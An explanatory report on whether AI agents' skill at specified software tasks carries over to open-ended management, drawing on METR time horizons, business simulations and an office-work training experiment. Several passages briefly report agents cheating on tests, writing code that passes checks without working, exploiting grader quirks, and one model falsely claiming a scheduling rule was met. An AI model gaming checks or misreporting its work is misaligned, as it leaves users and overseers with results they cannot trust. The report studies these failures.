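# Whether skill at software tasks transfers to open-ended planning and management by AI agents

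## Specified software work and open-ended management

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes thousands of times. In 2026 agents can finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer days, provided that somebody has stated what the program must do and has a way to check it. Running a business or a research programme is different work, because whoever is in charge has to decide what is worth doing, divide money and people among the possibilities, and sustain a plan for months while results come in slowly. Whether agents that write good software can also do this is an open question, and much of the evidence people cite comes from tests that don't measure this ability.

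### Why software suits training and testing

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It puts together the text the model reads, connects the model to its tools, stores notes for later steps and handles errors. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. In ShellBench, a test of everyday errands involving email, calendars and bills, changing the harness changed the order of the models. According to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness named Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The choice of model usually mattered more than the harness, though the harness counted for more among the stronger models.

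The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. All later training is called post-training, and the important part for agents is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because this takes a great many attempts, scoring has to be quick and cheap.

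Software meets that condition unusually well. If the task is to repair a function that miscounts the days in February, a computer can test each attempted repair within seconds and use the result (pass or fail) as a checkable reward, with no person reading the code. Deciding whether a bakery should open a second branch is much harder to check. The result takes a year or more to arrive, nobody can rerun the year with the other decision, and a good result may owe a lot to luck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in picking a new research direction.

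Checks that are easy to run are not always reliable. An agent may find the answer key, or write code that passes the tests but does nothing useful. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports how many attempts would have passed but received a zero for this kind of cheating. During training, undetected cheating earns the same reward as an honest repair.

The convenience of software tasks affects testing as well as training. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, describes the tasks used for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as "self-contained and well-specified", with automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from real ones: automatic scoring leaves less room for value judgments, no task involves other agents, few make a limited resource matter, and few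 penalise mistakes. A good deal of knowledge work is well specified, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measurements reveal almost nothing about the automation of knowledge work. But managers deal all day with the things these tasks mostly leave out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the result a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Software is thus overrepresented both in what agents practise and in what researchers measure.

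### Two axes

The question of whether software skill transfers has two parts. The first is whether the skill carries over from code to other subjects, such as accounting, law or retail. The second is whether it carries over from specified tasks to open-ended ones. A task is specified if someone has fixed the goal and the test of success before work begins, and open-ended if the agent must choose the goals, priorities or standard of success itself. Together, these two distinctions give four kinds of task.

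| | Specified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixing a reported bug | Choosing which research project to pursue |
| Other subjects | Preparing a financial model to a brief | Running a shop |

Bug-fixing is the kind of work most familiar to agents, but its difficulty still varies. VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a working program of about 8,400 lines, then gave four models the error reports and three attempts at each fault. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and its cheaper sibling Claude Opus 5.5 in nine. All four models repaired the simplest fault on every attempt, but none repaired the one in which two errors hid each other.

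A reviewer can check the figures in a financial model prepared to a brief against the source files, even though the work has nothing to do with programming. The first step in such work is finding the right numbers, which the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark tests with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, including one on California Medicaid's spending on medical transport. OpenAI claims that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

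Choosing a research project is a task close to software but without a specification. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. Its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Other research benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench-Science, measure how well models carry out research that somebody else has chosen. That test, led by researchers at Stanford, consists of technically demanding workflows from scientists' own work, and its stated aim is to free scientists for tasks such as defining research questions. The best model at its first release completed 30% of the workflows; Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has since scored 74.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

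Running a shop lacks the familiar subject and fixed test of a specified software task. The shopkeeper has to choose stock, prices and suppliers, and to some extent decide what would count as a good year. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes giving Fable 5.2 roughly this kind of task. The instruction was to launch a business that makes at least $20,000 in a year and needs no more than 20 minutes a month from its owner. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that alerts equipment sales representatives to park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. This work can be inspected immediately and looks competent, but whether the service was a good choice depends on customers who had not yet seen it.

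The $20,000 target also shows that specification comes in degrees, because the instruction set a goal and left nearly everything else open. A large task can still be well specified. A METR researcher's post of March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. A C compiler is a huge piece of work, but the language has a written standard, and existing compilers supply the right answer for any test program.

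An agent's performance on one kind of task does not settle how it will perform on another. An agent that can both fix bugs and work with spreadsheets has handled a change of subject, but both tasks have clear goals and results that can be checked quickly, and it may still fail at work that lacks them. Likewise, an agent that runs a shop badly may lack judgment, or it may just know little about retail. Even related tasks can differ widely in difficulty, and programming can be the harder one. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of its own research work in October 2026, reports that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and in 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users.

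### The parts of management

Management here means allocating money, time and people over a long period under uncertainty, with responsibility for the overall result. Nobody can observe this directly, but an observer can record its parts. A useful example is *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation built at Princeton in which an agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end.

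- Setting priorities. The agent has 34 tools and may use them as often as it likes in each simulated week. A log of its actions reveals what it attended to and what it ignored.
- Allocating resources. There are 26 groups of customers, which respond differently to each advertising channel, and a dollar that goes on advertising is not available for research or support.
- Gathering hidden information. The simulator conceals how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay. The agent can query sales records, read simulated social media or buy market research, and it matters whether it does so before or after setting its prices.
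- Forecasting. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, and mistakes surface later as cancellations. When an agent writes code to project its future cash, as the strongest ones did, an observer can compare the projection with what happened.
- Delegating. The tools in CEO-Bench include no staff to direct, so evidence on this has to come from elsewhere, for instance from projects in which one agent hands pieces of the work to others (subagents) and checks what they return.
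- Revising a plan. Tastes drift and competitors raise customers' expectations. The thing to record is how long the agent persists after the first signs that its plan has stopped working.
- Stopping. A manager must refuse bad deals, abandon failing projects and judge when a job is done. In software a passing set of tests often settles the last of these. Without one, agents can stop too early: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions assignments at OpenAI that looked complete and still needed substantial correction by people.

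A single final score mixes all of this together. An agent that goes bankrupt may have forecast the cash shortage correctly and then done nothing about it. Simulations of this type can also make transfer hard to measure because they require coding themselves. The agent in CEO-Bench runs the company by writing Python programs and database queries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the task demands coding and data analysis as well as strategic thinking. If agents that program well also do well there, their coding skill may explain part of their success.

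### Learned transfer and correlation across models

"Transfer" can mean either that training on one kind of work improves performance on another (learned transfer) or that models that score well on one test also tend to score well on another (correlation across models).

Finding out whether training on software tasks improves management skill requires an experiment. Researchers would take two copies of the same model, train one further on software tasks with checkable rewards, and give the other an equal amount of training on something unrelated. They would then test both copies on management tasks that neither had practised, using the same harness and enough runs to average out luck. The difference in performance would be the effect of the software training. A third copy, trained on management itself, would help researchers judge whether that effect is large or small.

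A correlational study needs only scores from many models on a software test and a management test, ideally run in one common harness. This is far cheaper because the models already exist, and the results can help somebody choose a model. But the study cannot identify a cause, because a developer with more computing power and better data will tend to produce a model that does better at everything, whether or not one skill feeds another. Two strong models can also rank in a different order on software than they do overall. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 points to 164, but trailed it on software by 164 to 167.

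When a new model improves at several kinds of task, people may mistake the correlation for transfer. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and Hindustan Times reported improvement even on robot tasks for which the model had no explicit training. This may well be some form of transfer, but the two versions probably differ in many ways, and without a control copy nobody outside the company can tell which difference caused the improvement. In other cases, direct training is the more likely explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK, so a gain in office work after that release may come directly from that practice.

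A weak correlation would not rule out learned transfer either. If software training improved every model's management skill by about the same amount, other factors would determine how the models ranked as managers.

### The present level of software skill

By November 2026 the best agents could do most of the work in a large, clearly described software project. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, and allows up to 20 hours for each. Hindustan Times reports average scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* explains that these are average marks over five runs, so a score of 69.9% does not mean that the agent finished 70% of the tasks. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder, coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and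 produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. Agents do less well on ordinary requests to change an existing program. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes a test that researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built from real coding sessions. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the acceptance criteria on average, but met all of them in only 26.4% of the 273 tasks, and in 17.9% of those that required connected changes across a whole codebase. The researchers chose sessions in which users had struggled with AI tools, so the test is harder than typical work. On research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

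Several older tests no longer help to compare models. On SvelteBench, a test of code for a web framework, 31 models score 100%, while Opus 5.5, which came within one repair of Fable 5.2 in VentureBeat's trial, ranks 71st with 93.3%, so the ranking is mostly noise. Some newer tests are realistic but small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test with only ten tasks, of which the best agent resolved 38.8%. It uses private code that the firm licensed from real companies, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. METR's suite of software tasks, the best-known test, ran out of hard problems in the spring of 2026, and METR warns that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reach about a working week on the much longer tasks METR added in November.

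## How long a task AI can finish, in software and elsewhere

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Whether an agent with a one-week horizon could take over any week of a person's work, including a manager's, depends on what METR measures, how much the horizon varies between subjects, and why agents fail more often on longer tasks.

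### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step method for estimating how long a task AI can finish, using 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests share-trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours.

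1. Skilled professionals do the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Failed attempts don't count, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.
2. The agent attempts each task several times: about eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure. Each attempt either passes or fails. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level that people reached.
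3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

The curve is logistic. If T is the length of a task and H is the agent's 50% horizon, then

success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, success is one half. With the typical slope on METR's tasks, each doubling of length makes the odds of failure about 1.8 times as high. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on about 35% of tasks that take 200 minutes, and it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

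The horizon measures how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

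In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in the fit. METR (2026) says that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that results depend more on such choices of analysis as the suite runs out of hard tasks. The suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them; the other 26 lengths are estimates. This explains METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours. The estimate of a working week for the newest models comes from the longer tasks that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in METR's November update.

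The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon, although it also depends on the choice of tasks. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but on the January suite they doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' results and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

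### The comparison with other subjects

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. METR used published scores, ran almost no new tests, and took human completion times from whatever sources it could find. The table lists the main benchmarks and METR's own suite.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
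| METR's suite | Software and research tasks | Timed professionals; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in open-source programs | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The author's usual times for easy, medium and hard puzzles |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The author's own attempts at 28 problems |
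| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | A three-hour exam divided among its 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Times given by two experts |
| OSWorld | Using a computer from images of the screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between interventions, at assumed speeds |
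| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

For several benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon H and the slope β. It therefore used the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the lengths of the benchmark's tasks, as many of these horizons were.

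Software, mathematics and science questions had similar horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, but grew about as fast. The horizon for driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR gave no horizon for videos because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Even within software, the time a task takes a human may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

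These levels describe models available by the first half of 2025, when the leading software horizon was about 100 minutes, so they are too old to use as estimates of what agents can do now. The reason for the gap in computer use remains useful. More than 75% of the failed attempts examined in OSWorld included inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had written down a sensible plan. Poor clicking can't be the whole explanation, since agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the page as text. Still, a short horizon in a new subject may reflect poor visual perception more than poor planning.

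Newer estimates are patchy. In a later note on the method's limits, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an August survey of long-task agents, found few benchmarks that report how long the tasks take people, which makes it hard to repeat the 2025 comparison with current models. Naam finds much shorter horizons in data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google than in METR's chart. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours also looks low if the horizon is a working week.

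METR points out that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The nine benchmarks cover different subjects, but nearly all of them have a fixed goal and results that are easy to score. Similar growth in mathematics and programming is therefore evidence about specified tasks in different subjects, but little evidence about open-ended tasks in any subject.

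### Newcomers, jobs and messy tasks

Part of the gap that Naam describes may come from which humans the agents are compared with. The professionals METR timed are skilled but start with no knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing outside contractors with maintainers on issues from METR's own code. In the four cases where they timed both groups, the contractors took five to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

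A working week is about 13 times as long as a three-hour task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the difference in knowledge alone could explain most of the gap. Four cases are far too few to settle this, but the point matters for management, where much of the skill is knowing things like which customer always pays late or why the last reorganisation failed. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) makes the same argument about email. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and models write fluently, but they usually lack the earlier conversations and the sender's preferences.

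METR also warns against treating a job as a pile of well-specified tasks. Even in software, results drop when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running the tests, because code that passes may still not be fit to merge. To study what separates real work from tidy tasks, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, one point for each that applies. They fall roughly into four groups:

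- Resources and mistakes: the task uses up something limited, the starting state is hard to restore, or a mistake is likely to do permanent damage.
- Surroundings: the situation changes even if the agent does nothing, effects are hard to trace to their causes, opponents exploit weak play, or several processes need coordinating in real time.
- The standard of success: scoring is not fully automatic, the instructions leave out part of it, a useful result must meet unstated requirements, or the agent has no ready way to check its answer.
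- Other demands: the problem comes from real life, is unusual, requires the agent to seek out information, or requires it to modify or improve itself.

Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower than the task's length would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A real shop has most of the factors in the first three groups, so it lies outside the range they studied, and multiplying 8.1% by its score to estimate the drop in success would be guesswork.

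In the same data, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half between January 2023 and May 2025, which is METR's strongest evidence for optimism. The messier half was still fairly tidy, though, and messiness that slows people down doesn't always hinder a model. When METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the question vaguer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rose from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for a report title that didn't exactly match the file.

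The November update adds tasks that depend on judgment, such as the evaluation designs that METR's staff rejected. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A constant rate of failure

If agents fail at a steady rate, one number is enough to predict their success at any length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model soon after METR published its first results. Every minute of human-equivalent work carries the same risk of failure, so an agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does:

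success = 2^(−T/H)

An AI agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, H, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. Its success rate on a task of length T is 2^(−T/H), so its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is H × log2(1.25), or about 0.32 H.

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The constant-rate model puts its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's curve gave 27 minutes. For a task lasting 9 hours 38 minutes, twice the 50% horizon, the constant-rate model predicts a 25% success rate, while a logistic curve through METR's two points gives about 40%. The agent therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-rate model predicts.

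The 27-minute figure is less reliable than it looks. METR explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. The 50% figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

If the mismatch is real, it has two possible explanations. The risk of failure may decline during a task, perhaps because agents make their worst mistakes while working out what is wanted. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord came to this view in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. Alternatively, tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent almost never fails on some kinds of task and almost always fails on others, the easy kinds keep the average success rate up at long lengths and the hard kinds pull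 it down at short ones. This flattens the curve even if the risk stays constant within each task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which fits this explanation well.

Zhao proves that a horizon curve isn't enough to distinguish the two. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is here, the risk of failure could be falling, constant or rising within a task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If the risk is constant, four attempts at a task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a task four times as long. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the 50% horizon, however much tasks vary, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao cites calculations by Merlet Echavarría in which that length was only about 2.3 or 2.4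 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which suggests that the risk rises within a task.

Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk of failure. For all five of the strongest models in the older data, it found evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result on the full set of tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The risk could also rise because difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need, even if the agent doesn't change as it works. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, also found that risk accelerates, and that success can collapse in as few as 16 steps when the agent directs itself.

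The mismatch is evidence against the assumption that all tasks of a given length share one constant failure rate. It does not justify trusting an agent more after several hours of work without trouble.

### Errors that can be repaired and errors that compound

In every model in this argument, a task succeeds or fails once. Management seldom works like that, because some mistakes can be repaired and others compound. A shopkeeper who sets a price too high loses some sales but can lower it the next week. One who forgets to pay a supplier may lose the supplier, then the stock, then the customers.

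If a manager makes 500 decisions and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of making no mistakes is about 0.7%. If any mistake ruined the business, nearly every manager would fail. With the same error rate, nearly all might do well if they noticed and corrected most of their mistakes. The outcome also depends on how quickly a manager notices a mistake, how much harm it does in the meantime, and whether anyone can reverse it. A time horizon doesn't measure any of these, or degrees of success, such as a shop that survives but earns half of what it could.

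Counting an agent's steps is not a reliable way to measure the length of a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run in which an agent took 98 actions. The two that mattered, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The paper also distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, since repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. Year-long business simulations can run to more than 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) even though each decision is simple.

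### Why agents fail on longer tasks

The simplest explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks is that small mistakes add up. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested this fairly directly by lengthening tasks in stages. In tasks set in a physical environment, success fell from 93% at the shortest setting to 7% at the longest for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and from 96% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These are older models, and the averages come from only three runs. Accumulated mistakes alone can't easily explain why agents could finish much longer tasks in programming than in computer use, unless agents make mistakes far more often in some subjects.

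A second possibility is that the agent's own history hurts its performance. The agent reads its earlier steps before choosing the next one, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% within a longer history, even though they still had the information they needed. Most of the failures came from losing track of the goal and getting stuck in loops. Training may also contribute, because long practice tasks cost more to build and run, so developers probably use fewer of them.

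Agents may also fail at long tasks because these require specialist knowledge that is hard to look up, although this seems unlikely in programming and machine learning, where models have extensive knowledge. Long tasks also tend to be less well defined, so they depend more on judgment. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when they had no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function, with a penalty for every test. Agents also guessed how an unfamiliar tool worked and read its documentation only after an error.

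Long tasks also require an agent to manage its own effort, by dividing up its time and recognising when an approach has failed. The typical failure to do this changed between generations of models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and found that in 12 the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed runs by the later o1, only two failed this way, but in 16 the agent gave up too early or submitted an answer without checking it. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

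If most failures come from slips and muddled records of earlier steps, training that makes agents steadier at long software projects should also help them run a business. If the cause is weak judgment about what is worth doing, agents could practise on specified tasks indefinitely without their judgment improving much. The causes can also operate together, and horizon data alone can't separate them. Zhao suggests an experiment that might separate them by giving agents the same task at several lengths, repeating each version many times, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

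## Training experiments on transfer between kinds of work

Researchers can look for learned transfer directly by training a model on one kind of work and testing it on another. Two hypotheses lead to different predictions about how software training should affect a model's performance as a manager.

The optimistic one is that long tasks share a core, whatever their subject. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, call this core goal-directed execution and divide it into four behaviours. One of their examples is an agent that has to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which ones to renew, renegotiate or cancel. It can go wrong in each behaviour:

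- Choosing the next goal. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes them easy to compare but hides an annual contract that renews automatically next week.
- Keeping track of the situation. It notices that automated accounts produce most of the activity, then counts only human logins, so a heavily used tool looks idle.
- Holding to the main goal. It closes a gap in the budget by cancelling a cheap tool that another tool, which the company is keeping, depends on.
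- Verifying the result. It checks that its list of spending is consistent but never looks for subscriptions that employees put on their own cards.

Programmers make the same kinds of mistake. If the four behaviours are general, an agent that practises them on code should also get better at running a shop.

The pessimistic hypothesis is that checkable rewards teach habits that work only with quick, clear feedback. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward. In programming, that may be a habit of trying something, running the tests and patching until they pass. This habit is little use in running a shop, where it can take months to find out whether a supplier was a good choice. What the model learns could be even narrower. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that a model can earn rewards by exploiting quirks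 of its training environment, such as the format of the tools or the way the grader reads a file. New tasks from the same environment have the same quirks, so a good score on them doesn't rule this out.

Evidence from mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, is mixed. *M2A* (2026), a paper on combining mathematical and agent skills, cites studies in which models specialised in mathematics gained little in coding or agent planning. But *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that trained only on mathematics, with a tool for running code, and improved on a range of other reasoning tasks.

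An agent could also learn both to keep track of its requirements and to rely on fast feedback. The two hypotheses' predictions therefore differ most for work where feedback comes late or not at all.

### Training on office work, testing on software

Ritchie and colleagues looked for the shared core by training a model on office work and testing it on software tasks. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that a few hundred well-made tasks can improve a model broadly. They started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download.

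The 363 training tasks covered office work such as documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, and none involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and the researchers broke one such attempt into 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep. At the end of each attempt, a program checked the resulting files against several criteria.

Training had two stages. In the first, a warm-up, another model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the tasks, and Qwen learned to imitate 3,000 attempts that scored above 0.9 out of 1. Without this step, Qwen succeeded too rarely to learn much from pass-or-fail rewards. In the second, reinforcement learning, Qwen made eight attempts at each task. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

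The table combines results from Ritchie and colleagues and from the companion paper by Mehta and colleagues on the same training run. Each figure is a percentage score, with one attempt per task.

| Test | Work tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 40 tasks of the same type as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks that combine many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
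| τ²-Bench | Customer-service conversations | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Giving correct instructions to tools | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Technical tasks at the command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The gain on Toolathlon is not very surprising, because the training tasks reused some of its tools. SWE-Bench Pro, the most important test here, has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points means about 42 more tasks solved. If the tasks are independent, that is about two and a half times the standard error, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks and could easily be noise.

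Ritchie and colleagues took 103 tasks that the model had passed only after training and compared its attempts from before and after to see what had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the first mistake in each failed attempt, and the researchers checked its reports against the original logs. They found that the attempts before and after training differed in similar ways in office work and in software.

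One office task was to plan a student's courses, all of which had to be at second-year level. The original model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later put it back in while fixing an overloaded semester and claimed that every course satisfied the rule. In a software task, it wrote a correct text parser, then changed it to pass an outdated test that expected the old behaviour. Both times, the model fixed a local problem by breaking a requirement it had already met. The trained model kept to the requirement in both tasks.

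The trained model also chose better goals. When asked how often homepage clicks led to store visits, the original model divided clicks by visits. It got rates above 100%, noted that this was odd, and continued. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a software task with a similar problem, the original model wrote its own version of a function that the project already had, while the trained model found and used the existing one.

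The two models also differed in how they kept track of information and checked it, in both kinds of work. The original model discarded spreadsheet values because they were stored as formulas, and in a software task it missed the project's existing system for validating names. It also declared a library catalogue complete after reading a partial extract of 44 books, and moved some program functions without searching for code that still used the old ones. The trained model avoided all four mistakes.

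Statistics for all 731 software tasks are consistent with this. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread less material, and its average change to a program shrank from about 416 added lines to 112. Shorter changes aren't always better, and none of these figures measures how well the model kept to its main goal.

The paired examples come only from tasks where training helped. SWE-Bench Pro had 77 such tasks, but the net gain was only about 42. If both figures come from the same runs, the trained model also failed about 35 tasks that the original model had solved, and those failures would be just as informative.

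Several other features of the experiment might explain part of the gain:

- Rewards for effort. Mehta and colleagues explain that an attempt meeting fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for calling tools, using several different ones and finishing normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trying harder. This explains the extra software testing less well, since the effort reward gave no specific credit for running tests.
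- The imitated model. Kimi K2.6 had presumably learned to program before it demonstrated the office tasks. Some of the working habits that Qwen copied may have come from software in the first place, and the experiment didn't separate the warm-up from the reinforcement learning.
- Overlap in tools. The training tasks included work in a terminal, so the gap between office work and software was smaller than the names suggest.
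- Familiar code. SWE-Bench Pro uses public software projects, and the researchers couldn't check whether Qwen had seen the code or the fixes during its original training. Both versions had the same exposure, but the trained one may simply have become better at using what it remembered.

Ritchie and colleagues did only one training run, on one model. They did not train a second copy on an equal amount of software work, so nobody knows whether office tasks are an efficient way to improve programming. They write that their causal explanation "remains a hypothesis".

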